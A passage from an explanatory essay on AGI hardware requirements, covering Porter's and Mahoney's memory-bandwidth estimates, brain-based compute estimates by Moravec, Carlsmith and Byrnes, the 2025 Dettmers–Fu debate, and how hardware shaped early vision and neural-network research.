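| In order, 8 bytes per entry | 48 billion | 12.5 seconds |
| In order, 2 bytes per entry | 192 billion | 3.1 seconds |

A pass has to take one second, so the same machine is about 160 times too slow (Porter rounded this to 200) or about three times too slow, depending on how it reads memory.

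Reading the matrix in order is fifty times faster than reading scattered entries, so it saves time only when at least one entry in fifty is in use. A full table for 60 million neurons would have 3.6 × 10^15 entries, and only one in 6,000 would correspond to a synapse. At two bytes per entry, the table would fill 7,200 terabytes, and reading it at 192 billion entries a second would take more than five hours.

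Porter described a partial solution to this problem. The program stores only the entries in use, with their addresses, and works on one group of nodes at a time, each small enough for its values to fit in the processor's fast cache. His figures allow a rough estimate of the resulting speed. Each server would handle 2.5 million neurons, whose values take 5 megabytes at two bytes each and so fit in a processor's 8 megabytes of cache. Reading 3 terabytes of links in order takes the system about 8 seconds. Updating the values in cache, at Porter's optimistic 96 billion accesses a second, takes about 12 seconds if each update needs a read and a write. The system would then be around ten times too slow, far from both of his headline figures.

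He still thought that designing around matrices would be "highly constraining" for early research. An AGI would probably filter out most messages as unimportant, and the set of active links would change from moment to moment, so no fixed order would suit it for long. The network between servers was another limit, carrying about 200 million short messages a second, a twentieth of the number of scattered updates. Porter thought this was roughly balanced, because one message could lead to several updates on the receiving server.

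### Whether bandwidth or processing was the bottleneck

Porter and Mahoney had argued about memory two weeks earlier, in a discussion of a new supercomputer. Mahoney thought computers already had about the right ratio of processing power to memory to bandwidth. He estimated that a PC could simulate a cubic millimetre of brain tissue, with 10^9 synapses. Porter (2008), in *IBM, Los Alamos scientists claim fastest computer*, replied that a PC could manage only 10 to 20 million scattered memory updates a second, so it would be 50 to 100 times too slow even if each synapse needed only one update per second.

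Placing related data close together would reduce the number of slow accesses, but Porter pointed out that a machine holding all the knowledge about a subject would be overloaded whenever that subject came up, while the others sat idle. He recalled that when researchers put Shruti, a system for reasoning in a neural network, on a parallel computer from Thinking Machines, they scattered its data at random to spread the work evenly. Scattering data also increases the number of messages sent between machines.

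Derek Zahn, another participant, drew a different lesson from the same trend. Arithmetic was becoming fast compared with memory access, so to benefit, an AGI design would have to do a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetched. He thought researchers could make each simulated neuron much more complicated with almost no loss of speed, because the processor spent most of its time waiting for signals from other neurons. This advice was useful for designs that could use more complicated neurons, but it offered little to researchers who wanted to follow many simple links.

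Mahoney returned to the problem in a November 2009 message, which Luke (2009) quoted in his reply in *The Jaguar Supercomputer*. He calculated that a network as large as the human brain would run about a billion times too slowly if the computer read each connection from a random address. That figure assumes one read at a time, and a supercomputer with tens of thousands of processors can make many at once. He proposed instead dividing the network into cubes of one cubic millimetre and giving each cube its own processor. Most connections in the brain are short, so the matrix for each cube would be fairly full. With 10^5 neurons, it would have 10^10 entries, of which 10^9, or one in ten, would be in use, well above the one in fifty at which reading in order becomes worthwhile.

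Mahoney counted only the arithmetic when he estimated that one ordinary processor could handle a cube. If each entry takes one byte and the processor goes through the matrix ten times a second, it has to read 100 gigabytes a second. Each processor in Jaguar, the supercomputer he was discussing, could read about 13 gigabytes a second. An H100 can read 3,350, which is more than enough, but it would do ten times as much arithmetic as the connections require.

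### Loosemore's objections

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher on the list, thought Porter was working on the wrong problem. He replied to the post about server prices that the difficulty was understanding how to build an intelligent system. Every year since 1970, he wrote, people had promised rapid progress from better hardware, and they had always justified it with a belief that their approach would work. Porter answered that nobody had fairly tested his own prediction. In 1970, after a year of reading about AI, he had decided that a human-level system would need many terabytes of memory and the ability to access much of it several times a second. He had therefore dismissed Marvin Minsky's much more optimistic forecasts, and since then nobody had tried to build an AGI on a machine that large.

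Loosemore asked what the threshold was based on, and whether Porter had ever estimated the number of concepts in a human brain, the number of experiences in a lifetime, or the rate at which people combine ideas into larger ones. Porter gave no such figures in the exchange. In 2007 and 2008 he had calculated, starting from synapses, what it would take to imitate a brain's activity, which may be much more than a well-designed program needs.

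The calculation that Loosemore wanted is easy to begin. If a person forms one new chunk of knowledge every waking second for 20 years, at 16 hours a day, the total is about 4 × 10^8 chunks, or 4 × 10^11 bits at Porter's 1,000 bits each. This is 400 times Mahoney's figure of 10^9 and well below Porter's range. But the rate of one a second is a guess, and it would be hard to argue against a rate ten times higher or lower.

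Loosemore also objected to Porter's evidence, which was the Serre and Poggio model, a neural network by Geoffrey Hinton that learned to read handwritten digits, and a program by Robert Hecht-Nielsen that learned from text to write a plausible next sentence. Loosemore saw a wide gulf between the first stage of object recognition and the ability to learn and use abstract concepts in any domain. He asked sarcastically whether Hinton's network could recognise a letter "A" formed by two people leaning against each other and holding something horizontal between them. Porter had expected that people might call these systems narrow AI, and had written when citing them that their methods had general uses. For example, a hierarchy that tolerates small shifts in an image might also match ideas that are similar but not identical. He claimed that researchers understood enough about AGI to learn a lot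 from building prototypes on better machines, not that anyone had solved it.

Loosemore was right about what those systems could do in 2008, and the Serre model does not show how to get from recognising animals to reasoning about them. Porter's examples look better in hindsight, since neural networks became far more general once researchers had larger machines. However, the successful networks relied on the dense arithmetic that Porter had found too constraining, and most had no network of explicit concepts. Their success supports his view that hardware was limiting promising methods, but gives little support to the architecture he wanted to run.

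Mahoney had argued more generally in the 2007 discussion that, in hindsight, AI had lacked enough hardware all along, but nobody since the 1950s had known it at the time. If he was right, the long record of failed promises doesn't show that the next machine will be too small, or provide a way to tell when a machine is large enough.

### Updating fewer nodes, or updating them less often

The formula for the computation required assumes that every node updates every time. If only 1% of a network is active at any moment, a system that skips inactive nodes needs only a hundredth of the operations. The memory requirement stays the same, since any node may become active later. Porter mentioned a claim that only about 1% of synapses have any effect. If that were true, his 24 servers could come close to the speed of a rat's cortex even with scattered reads.

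Skipping inactive nodes saves less time than the number skipped suggests, because the remaining reads are scattered through memory. If scattered access is fifty times slower than reading in order, visiting only the active nodes is slower than reading everything unless fewer than 2% are active. Language models avoid this penalty by skipping large blocks of parameters. Kimi K2 uses about 32 billion of its trillion parameters (3%) for each token, but it selects them in groups of many millions, so the chips can read each group in order. This suits knowledge that divides into large blocks, but it helps less when the relevant facts are single links in many different places.

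Updating the higher levels more slowly also saves computation. A robot's hand needs new commands many times a second, but its goal may stay the same for minutes. In February 2025 the company Figure described Helix, which controls humanoid robots using two neural networks. The larger one has 7 billion parameters, interprets camera images and spoken instructions, and runs 7 to 9 times a second. The smaller one has 80 million parameters and turns the larger one's output into movements 200 times a second.

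| Part of Helix | Parameters | Updates per second | Parameters read per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene and language | 7 billion | about 8 | 56 billion |
| Movement | 80 million | 200 | 16 billion |
| Total | 7.08 billion | | 72 billion |
| Both parts at the faster rate | 7.08 billion | 200 | 1.4 trillion |

Running the two parts at different rates cuts the number of parameter reads about twentyfold. At two bytes per parameter, the controller needs to read about 144 gigabytes a second, compared with 2,800 if both parts ran at 200 updates a second. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for robots that went on sale in 2025, can read 273 gigabytes a second. A slow upper level can therefore determine whether a design can run on a computer inside the robot. In January 2026 Figure announced Helix 02, which adds a network of 10 million parameters for balance and coordination that runs 1,000 times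 a second.

The robot reacts more slowly to anything that only the larger network can recognise. The movement network may issue 25 commands before it gets a new interpretation of the scene, which is fine for putting away groceries but riskier when a child runs into the room. The method also saves very little in a system like the Serre model, where nearly all the units are in the lower levels and have to keep up with the video. It works best for designs with most of their parameters at the top, which would probably include an AGI with a lot of abstract knowledge.

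### Running slower than real time

Researchers can also let the system run slowly. In April 2000, someone on a mailing list asked what use a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a person. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Hofstadter Symposium*, answered that it would be very useful because it could rewrite its own source code, however slowly, and would run much faster on the next year's hardware.

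At that speed, one second of thought takes 11.6 days, so a conversation would be impossible, but a patient researcher could check a single step of reasoning. Smaller slowdowns are practical. Spaun, a simulated brain from 2012 with 2.5 million neurons, could recognise digits, remember lists and write its answers with a simulated arm. On an eight-core machine, each second of simulated time took about two and a half hours, or about 9,000 times longer than real time. Its designers could still test it because each task took only a few seconds of simulated time and they had worked out most of the connections in advance.

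Slowness matters most when a system has to learn from experience. On Porter's $850,000 system with scattered reads, a minute of a rat's activity would take about 2.6 hours, which is tolerable for an experiment, but two months of growing up would take 26 years. At the matrix speed, the same two months would take about half a year. The fiftyfold difference may therefore not matter for checking whether a mechanism works, but it determines whether anyone can find out what the system learns.

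A program could learn more efficiently than a child, however. Luke suggested in the 2009 discussion that a program could present an input, compare the output with the correct one and make an immediate correction, whereas a child gets feedback late and mixed up with everything else. He admitted that his estimate of the data required was a complete guess. A program can also process recorded data at any speed. A robot learning by trial and error has to keep up with the objects it handles unless it practises in a simulation, which also needs computing power.

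### The machines that Porter expected

Porter expected hardware to solve the memory problem fairly soon. In 2007 he predicted that in seven years a machine with 10^13 bytes of storage, a third of it in fast memory, could be built for about $40,000 and sold for several hundred thousand dollars. It would have ten million simple processors next to the memory and make 20 trillion scattered accesses a second. The following year he hoped for chips with eight or more layers of memory stacked on the processor, connected by thousands of tiny vertical wires, which he expected in about six years.

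No company was selling such a machine in 2014. Stacked memory reached the market in 2015 in AMD's Radeon R9 Fury X, a $649 graphics card. It had 4 gigabytes of memory, placed beside the processor rather than on top of it, and could read 512 gigabytes a second. Matching the 3.3 terabytes of fast memory in Porter's machine would have taken about 830 cards, costing around $540,000, plus the computers and network to connect them. If each scattered access moves 64 bytes, the cards together could have made at most 6.7 trillion accesses a second. So Porter was roughly right about when stacked memory would arrive, and his selling price wasn't absurd for the memory alone, but his manufacturing cost was far too low.

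Small processors built into memory have developed more slowly. From 2019 the French company UPMEM offered modules with 128 processors for every 8 gigabytes. At that density, 3.3 terabytes would come with about 53,000 processors instead of ten million.

Nvidia says that Rubin, its accelerator for 2026, has 288 gigabytes of stacked memory and reads 22 terabytes a second. A rack of 72 has more than 20 terabytes of this memory and could in principle make about 25 trillion scattered accesses a second. Its internal network is also faster than the one Porter described. The rack matches his forecast for memory and speed about twelve years late. Such racks cost millions of dollars, and their processors work in groups that slow down when each processor follows a different link.

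Eleven Rubin chips would have enough memory for Porter's rat cortex. With scattered updates, each moving 64 bytes in and 64 bytes out, they could run it at up to three times real time, though actual programs would probably be much slower. If they read two-byte entries in order, they could go through the same number of synapses about 200 times a second. Reading in order is now about 64 times faster, a slightly wider gap than in 2008. Researchers who want to spread activation through a network of that size can now buy a machine that may be fast enough, but a design that reads its memory in order can still process far more for the same money.

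## Estimates of sufficient hardware drawn from the brain

Porter calculated the computing power needed to run a network the size of a rat's cortex. Other researchers have made similar calculations for the whole human brain to estimate how much hardware would be enough for a machine as capable as a person. The brain shows that some finite amount of computation is enough, but a program might do the same work with less, and knowing the amount doesn't tell us how to write the program. Most of the estimates fall between 10^13 and a few times 10^17 operations a second, while McCarthy's opinion about old computers implies a figure millions of times lower.

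### Moravec's retina

Moravec began his 1998 estimate with the retina, because biologists understood it unusually well and robot programmers had written code that did a similar job. The retina is a sheet of about 100 million neurons at the back of the eye, connected to the brain by a million fibres. Each fibre signals an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image, and Moravec estimated that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement in video.

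**1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS**

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying his estimate for the retina by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions a second, for the whole brain.

Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest step. Moravec put the number of neurons in the brain at 100 billion, 1,000 times as many as in the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of volume would have given him 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his estimate. Volume may be the better measure, since much of the brain consists of wiring between neurons. But both calculations depend on the rest of the brain doing about as much useful work for its size as the retina does. Moravec also warned that 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron were probably too few to simulate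 individual neurons. His estimate was for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

Moravec checked his estimate against chess. The special chips in Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, did the work of a computer with 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov's brain was one thirtieth efficient at chess, but nobody had measured this. The AI researcher Paul Christiano said in 2018 that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain is enough to play chess far better than a person. If so, Deep Blue needed so much computing power mostly because of how its designers had chosen to play chess, and its near parity with Kasparov is weak evidence of his brain's power.

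For memory, Moravec allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes. He expected a machine suitable for a humanlike robot to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. Hardware reached the speed he thought necessary roughly on time. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs up to 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. But it has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 1/4,000 of what Moravec thought necessary. He had noticed that computers always had about one megabyte of memory for each MIPS, and graphics cards broke that pattern.

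### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) compared four methods of estimating the answer. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts on the question for Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

His mechanistic method counts the signals passing between neurons and multiplies by the cost of imitating each one:

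**FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second × FLOP per spike at each synapse**

A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to others. Multiplying the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 FLOP per spike gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom. On a logarithmic scale, half of the range comes from the FLOP per spike, because nobody knows how much of a synapse's behaviour a program has to reproduce.

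The functional method starts with the computing power that programs use to imitate one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. The communication method estimates how much information neurons send one another and compares it with the traffic inside computers.

Carlsmith's limit method uses the brain's energy consumption to set an upper limit on its computation. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on temperature. At body temperature, the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures a second. If every necessary FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot be doing more than that many useful FLOP per second. The real figure is probably far lower, because the brain also uses energy for things other than computation, such as moving spikes along the whole length of a nerve fibre.

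Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed at under 10%. One H100 GPU has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so a million of them would have a combined peak of about 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Byrnes's gaming PC

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes started from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and arrived at a lower figure. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AGI at human speed. He defined human-level as able to do science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, and he allowed programmers three years to improve the software after the method for building such a system became widely known. He gave an 85% chance that a gaming PC from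 2033 could run one at no less than a fifth of human speed.

Byrnes thought 10^14 synapses was a much better count than 10^15, which he traced to an unexplained number in a talk and generous rounding. He also preferred one FLOP per spike to 100, citing a model in which a neuron's branches do little more than combine inputs with "and" and "or". These choices gave him an estimate of 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

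Byrnes then argued that a sensible program would need much less computing power, perhaps by a factor of 100, because it wouldn't simulate neurons at all. He compared it to the less exact Super Nintendo emulators, which ran the console's games on much slower PCs. He admitted that he had no justification for the factor of 100, left it out of his headline figure, and treated 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound.

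He estimated memory by comparing a person with GPT-3, a language model from 2020 with 175 billion parameters. He guessed that GPT-3 would compress to 100 gigabytes, and that it contained 100 times as much information about grammar, celebrities, insects and so on as any person. That would leave a person with one gigabyte of such knowledge. If that knowledge occupies about a tenth of the cortex, the whole cortex stores around 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse. As a check, 10 gigabytes is about what a person would accumulate by storing 100 bits a second for 25 years.

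Byrnes suggested two reasons why the brain might need so many synapses for so little information. One is that the visual cortex repeats the same filters in many places, which Mahoney had also noted. The other is that synapses compute as well as store information, so a fact used in 1,000 calculations may need 1,000 synapses.

An RTX 4090 can read a terabyte a second, which is enough to read 10 gigabytes 100 times. Byrnes thought that a person uses only a small part of memory at any moment. For example, someone may not notice that a painting resembles a drawing from school until a friend mentions the drawing. That would be odd if the brain searched all of its memory several times a second.

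In June 2024 Byrnes conceded that his limit of 10 gigabytes was probably too confident, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. He now preferred a limit of 100 gigabytes but kept his headline probabilities. The concession is bigger than he suggested, because 100 gigabytes would not fit in the card's memory, and even a card with enough memory would take a tenth of a second to read it all.

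The first doubt he listed was that researchers might miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and compensate with brute force. He also worried that his memory argument might be deeply confused, so that an AGI would need 10 to 100 terabytes of memory after all.

### Sparse connections on dense hardware

The most detailed objection in the comments was that a graphics card reaches its advertised speed only on dense tables. A brain's connections are sparse, so a table of them would be mostly zeros, as in Mahoney's matrices. The commenter calculated that if one in ten possible connections were in use, a table for 10^14 synapses would have 10^15 entries, and that the card would need 10^17 FLOP/s to process them all the required 100 times a second.

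To run at full speed, a card also needs to reuse each number it reads from memory. Language-model services do this by handling many users at once, but a single simulated brain has only one stream of input. The commenter estimated that the simulation would need about one byte of memory traffic per operation, or 10^14 bytes a second, which is the combined memory bandwidth of 100 RTX 4090s.

Byrnes's argument that the brain stores little information doesn't fully answer this, because information stored compactly can take more computation to use. A dictionary with an index takes more paper than one without, but a reader can find a word without going through every page. Similarly, a large sparse network can look up a fact using a few connections, while a small dense network may have to use all of its parameters. The critic thought that the brain was more like the large, sparse network and language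 models more like the small, dense one.

Byrnes replied that if the brain saved computation in this way, it should do more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3, but he estimated that it did a tenth as much. He compared 3 × 10^11 FLOP for a forward and backward pass through GPT-3 with 3 × 10^12 for the language areas of the cortex over 0.3 seconds. However, at the usual six operations per parameter, GPT-3's two passes would take about 10^12 FLOP, which reduces the gap to a factor of three. With a lower estimate for the brain, which the critic also considered reasonable, the brain does more thinking per FLOP than GPT-3. The comparison is therefore too uncertain to settle the argument. The critic added that the brain had learned language from perhaps a hundredth of the data, possibly because of its size.

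Another commenter, a computer engineer who works on AI chips, assumed 68 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, updated 1,000 times a second. That requires 6.8 × 10^16 operations a second, which 17 H100s could do at their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic. Memory is the main problem for an estimate that counts synapses, because at one byte per connection the network would take 68 terabytes, enough to fill 850 H100s.

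| Estimate | Operations per second | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | 10^14 | 100 terabytes |
| Carlsmith, mechanistic method | 10^13 to 10^17 | not estimated |
| Byrnes | at most 10^14 | 10 gigabytes, later 100 |
| Critic, on dense hardware | 10^17 | not estimated |
| Engineer, from connections | 6.8 × 10^16 | 68 terabytes |

When Byrnes was writing, the median forecast on the website Metaculus was 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for an AGI five years after its first demonstration. He suspected that many forecasters had assumed no important improvement in algorithms. He also noted that their definition of AGI was less demanding than his, so a very large language model might meet it by brute force.

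Byrnes and his critics disagreed most about memory, where their figures differ by a factor of about a thousand. One critic pointed out that Byrnes had started by assuming that a 2022 language model already held everything needed for human-level language, which was the hardest part of the question. Another open question is whether spare capacity helps a system learn, even when the finished knowledge would fit in much less space. Byrnes came to think it does, because a learner may need room to track a huge number of unlikely hypotheses, most of which it can discard later.

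### Twenty years or millions of years of training

All these figures are for running a system. In Byrnes's comparison of training, a person needs about 20 times the computation of one working year and an AI system needs "several hundred million" times. These multiples differ by a factor of roughly ten million.

The rules of thumb for language models show where such a large number can come from. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N operations, and each token it later processes takes 2N. Dividing the first by the second gives

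**training cost ÷ yearly running cost = 60N ÷ tokens processed per year**

Suppose a system processes one token a second all year, or about 3.2 × 10^7 tokens. With 70 billion parameters, training takes about 130,000 times as much computation as a year of use. With 10^14 parameters, one for each synapse in the brain, the ratio is about 190 million. Training a brain-sized model takes so much computation because, under the rule, the amount of training data increases with the number of parameters. Processing that data at one token a second would take 63 million years.

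People learn from much less. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested that millions of years of learning might be the best use of a brain this size, but that early humans died of other causes long before then. Byrnes thought there was some truth in this but doubted it was most of the explanation. He didn't believe the brain's useful capacity was large enough, and he expected the cortex to learn differently from a language model. People also reach plateaus in many skills well within a lifetime, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they stop learning millions of years too early.

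The difference between these ratios greatly affects how long a brain-like design would take to test. If Byrnes is right about both the computing power needed to run such a system and the ratio of 20, training one would take 20 years on a gaming card, or about a week on a thousand cards if the work divides evenly among them. At a ratio of 300 million, training would take 300 years even on a million cards.

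### McCarthy's old computers

McCarthy thought that computers were already fast enough 30 years before 2007. In about 1977, a new VAX ran at 1 MIPS, which is 100 million times slower than Moravec's estimate. McCarthy warned that not all of the opinions in the article were consensus views among AI researchers.

In a recorded talk, *AI will be simple*, McCarthy gave a historical reason for expecting the principles of intelligence to be simple. He imagined that AI takes 200 years to achieve and someone then writes a textbook on it. The hardest part would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years earlier. Leibniz invented binary numbers but missed propositional calculus, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", which Boole worked out 150 years later. If someone as able as Leibniz could overlook something that simple, researchers may be overlooking the principles of intelligence too. But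 a principle that is simple to state can still take a lot of computation to apply, as AIXI shows.

A single program that worked on a 1977 computer would prove McCarthy right. Evidence against him has to show that some necessary task is beyond such a machine, because a working program could exist even if nobody has found it. Byrnes mentioned such an objection to Yudkowsky's similar claim that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. The objection is that real-time vision needs at least a few operations on every pixel of every frame, which alone is too much for the chip.

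The same objection applies to the machines McCarthy had in mind. Moravec estimated that the retina processes ten million image points a second, so a 1 MIPS computer could execute only one instruction for every ten points. The Cray-1, the fastest computer of the time, peaked at about 160 million FLOP/s, or 16 operations per point, while the robot programs used about 100 instructions per detection. Even a much better program therefore almost certainly could not have given these machines human-like sight in real time.

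This objection would not apply to a system that only reads and writes text, but such a system would still need storage for its knowledge. Byrnes's original 10 gigabytes would have filled about 32 IBM 3350 disk drives, the largest that IBM sold in 1977, and reading all the drives in parallel would have taken more than four minutes. A program with a good index could look up only the facts it needed, and if Byrnes is right about human memory, people do something similar. McCarthy could therefore be right about a slow, blind reasoner with a roomful of disks. Better algorithms have greatly reduced the computation needed for many tasks, which supports his general attitude, but no measured gain comes close to showing that general intelligence would run at 1 MIPS.

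### Dettmers and Fu on the hardware of 2025

In December 2025 Tim Dettmers and Dan Fu disagreed about whether hardware limits rule out AGI. Dettmers teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, works at the Allen Institute for AI and is known for methods of running models with less precise numbers. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers (2025) argued that people in AI treat computation as abstract when it is physical. A chip has to move data to where it does arithmetic, and the resources this takes rise steeply with distance. Large caches are therefore slower than small ones, even when both use the same technology. As transistors shrink, arithmetic takes fewer resources and memory takes relatively more, so a manufacturer could easily make a chip that does arithmetic very fast but has no data to work on.

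Dettmers claimed that graphics processors stopped improving in performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he argued, manufacturers had added features that each give a one-time gain, such as stacked memory, circuits for multiplying matrices, and 16-bit, then 8-bit, then 4-bit numbers. He expected the gains from better arrangements of chips in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027. He also argued that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources, and that improving hardware used to cover much of that growth. Without those improvements, he expected only one or two more years of scaling. He considered the transformer, the standard architecture of language models, close to physically optimal.

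Fu replied that developers were using current chips badly. He teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and is a vice president at Together AI, which rents out AI computing and sells software expertise for running models efficiently, so it benefits if customers believe there is a lot of performance left to gain. Together AI's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025) summarises his argument that leading training runs often reached only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips could do, and that running a finished model often used less than 10%. He said four-bit training offered a further gain. He also called models a lagging indicator, because developers had trained the models of 2025 on older hardware and had yet to produce any from the largest clusters of new chips.

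Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would make training five times faster, or ten times faster if four-bit numbers also doubled the arithmetic speed. That matches Fu's order of magnitude, but nobody reaches 100%. Low utilisation can also result from the memory limits that Dettmers described. For example, the 70-billion-parameter model on two H100s uses only about 0.3% of their peak speed when it serves one user. Better software can raise utilisation by serving more users at once, but it cannot make the memory faster.

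Dettmers's conclusion requires both that chips have stopped improving and that present machines are too small for AGI, but he gave no estimate of how much computation AGI would take. If Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is about right, a single H100 has enough arithmetic speed, leaving memory and software as the remaining problems. Dettmers's standard for AGI was demanding, though, because it included physical work, and he expected data for training robots to remain too expensive.

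One reader of Dettmers's essay compared the brain's 40 watts with the megawatts used by AI systems and concluded that the brain must be doing something quite different from multiplying matrices. Another asked why Dettmers had ignored analogue hardware such as memristors, components that can store a value and compute with it in the same place. Byrnes had earlier dismissed energy as an obstacle, because electricity for a machine that used 1,000 times as much power as a 20-watt brain would cost about $2 an hour.

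When the two men met in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), they agreed that AI's effect would depend on how useful it was and how widely people adopted it. Fu said that AI agents could already help write kernels, the low-level programs that run on graphics chips and one of the hardest kinds of code to get right.

Results available by 2026 bear on parts of the dispute. NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit* reports that the company's four-bit format made training a model with 405 billion parameters about 1.9 times faster than eight-bit numbers, and that peak output when running models rose up to threefold. These figures, which are the manufacturer's own, support Fu's claim that four-bit training had more to give. But Dettmers had already listed four-bit numbers as the last of the one-off gains, so the figures don't show that another gain will follow. NVIDIA's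 Rubin reads memory more than six times as fast as an H100, a large improvement for designs limited by bandwidth. But Dettmers had made an exception for better memory, and his claim was about performance per cost, so a fair test would also need Rubin's price.

*My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) gives evidence that research can sometimes replace hardware. It describes how five researchers, starting with 32 graphics processors, developed a cheap way to train programming agents. With a couple of GPU-days of extra training on a private codebase, a 32-billion-parameter model could match or beat the larger model that had generated its training examples. This fits Dettmers's warning that software could make the big laboratories' hardware less valuable. It is weaker evidence that AGI needs little hardware, because the method depended on models that other companies had already trained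 at much greater expense.

Models have continued to improve in 2026, which counts against the plateau that Dettmers suspected in late 2025. He also predicted that scaling had one or two years left, which could extend to the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge that forecast. Byrnes's claim is harder to test because it concerns a program that nobody has written, so a language model that needs a whole data centre doesn't refute it.

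## How hardware decides which designs get a fair trial

Researchers judge a design by the versions of it they manage to run. If their hardware makes each trial slow, they may try only a few settings, never find good ones, and mistake a good design for a bad one. A design that suits the available chips badly also takes longer to test than a better-suited rival that needs the same number of operations.

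### Screening 7,500 vision models

*A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically Inspired Visual Representation* (Pinto, Doukhan and colleagues, 2009) measured how much settings matter in vision models like Serre and Poggio's. A poor score could mean that a model had bad settings, was too small or had too little training.

All the models in the study had three layers. Each layer applied 16 to 256 filters to a patch at every position in the layer below. The program then scaled each unit's output by the activity of its neighbours, applied a threshold and an upper limit, and sometimes reduced the resolution before the next layer. Signals only went upwards. The settings controlled the number and size of the filters, the scaling, the thresholds and the way the filters learned. *A High-Throughput Screening Approach to Discovering Good Forms of Biologically-Inspired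 Visual Representation*, a poster by Pinto, Cox and DiCarlo on the same work, reports 52 free settings and more than 10^25 possible models. Many published models were special cases of this general design.

The team picked settings at random for 7,500 models. Each model first learned from unlabelled video. For each patch of a frame, the program found the filters that matched best and made them a little more like the patch. One group of 2,500 learned from clips of the television series *Law and Order*, and the other two groups learned from videos of computer-generated cars, planes and boats tumbling through space.

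The program then ran a quick screening test. It froze the filters and trained a simple classifier on each model's output to tell cars from planes, using 150 images of each. Scores on new images ranged from 50%, which is chance, to more than 80%. The team kept the best five models from each group.

The team then ran those models and five leading vision systems on four further tests: telling cars from planes in new images, boats from animals, one computer-generated face from another, and one real person from another in photographs placed on natural backgrounds. The best model from the *Law and Order* group outperformed all five systems on every test, and combining the group's top five models gave even better results. The closest of the five systems was a descendant of the Serre and Poggio model. Some of the five had filters adjusted to each test, while the *Law and Order* models kept the filters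 they had learned from television. Retraining the top models on other clips, or from different random starting weights, gave roughly the same scores, so the models' settings mattered more than the choice of clips or starting weights.

The team checked that each rival matched its published results on a standard set of images, but did not search thousands of settings for any of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that searching settings improves results than that this family of models is better than its rivals.

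The team counted about one model in 500 as good, but that figure depends on their cutoff, since they selected the top five from each 2,500. At that rate, someone who tried ten random settings would have a 2% chance of finding a good model, and would need about 350 tries for a 50% chance. Educated guesses would not have helped much either, since the top five did not have clearly similar settings.

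The search took about a week on 23 PlayStation 3 game consoles, or 31 minutes per model on each console. The team estimated that the same search in MATLAB, a programming system common among researchers, would have taken over two years on the same budget. They also timed the main filtering step on other hardware.

| Hardware and program | Approximate cost | Speed relative to the first row |
|---|---|---|
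| One processor core, MATLAB | $1,500 with licence | 1 |
| Four processor cores, optimised code | $1,000 | 80 |
| PlayStation 3, optimised code | $400 | 222 |
| Four GTX 280 graphics cards, optimised code | $3,000 | 2,712 |

Much of the gain over MATLAB came from better programming. The console was less than three times as fast as an ordinary processor running optimised code, but about seven times as fast per dollar. A team with skilled programmers and no special hardware could have done the search in a couple of months for the same money. The graphics cards were faster still, and they changed the field within three years.

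### Old neural networks on graphics cards

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Switzerland asked whether the neural networks of the 1980s had only lacked size and training time. Researchers train such networks by back-propagation, which uses the error at the output to correct the weights in each layer. The correction signal shrinks as it passes back through many layers, and most researchers had turned to more complicated methods. The group trained large plain networks on a graphics card, which ran the main steps 40 times faster than the processor in the same computer.

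Their best network had 12 million weights and trained for 114.5 hours, which would have taken about six months without the card. The group distorted the training digits slightly before each pass, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with 0.39% for the best result published until then. A network with 1.3 million weights had an error rate of 0.49%. A team with only enough computing power to train the smaller network would have concluded, wrongly, that the complicated methods were better.

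The following year the group did the same for convolutional networks. Like the Serre model, these slide small filters over an image, but they learn the filters from labelled examples. Kunihiko Fukushima introduced the layout in his Neocognitron of 1980, and Yann LeCun's group had trained such networks by back-propagation since 1989. In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues trained large convolutional networks in days instead of months, and used the time saved to compare settings.

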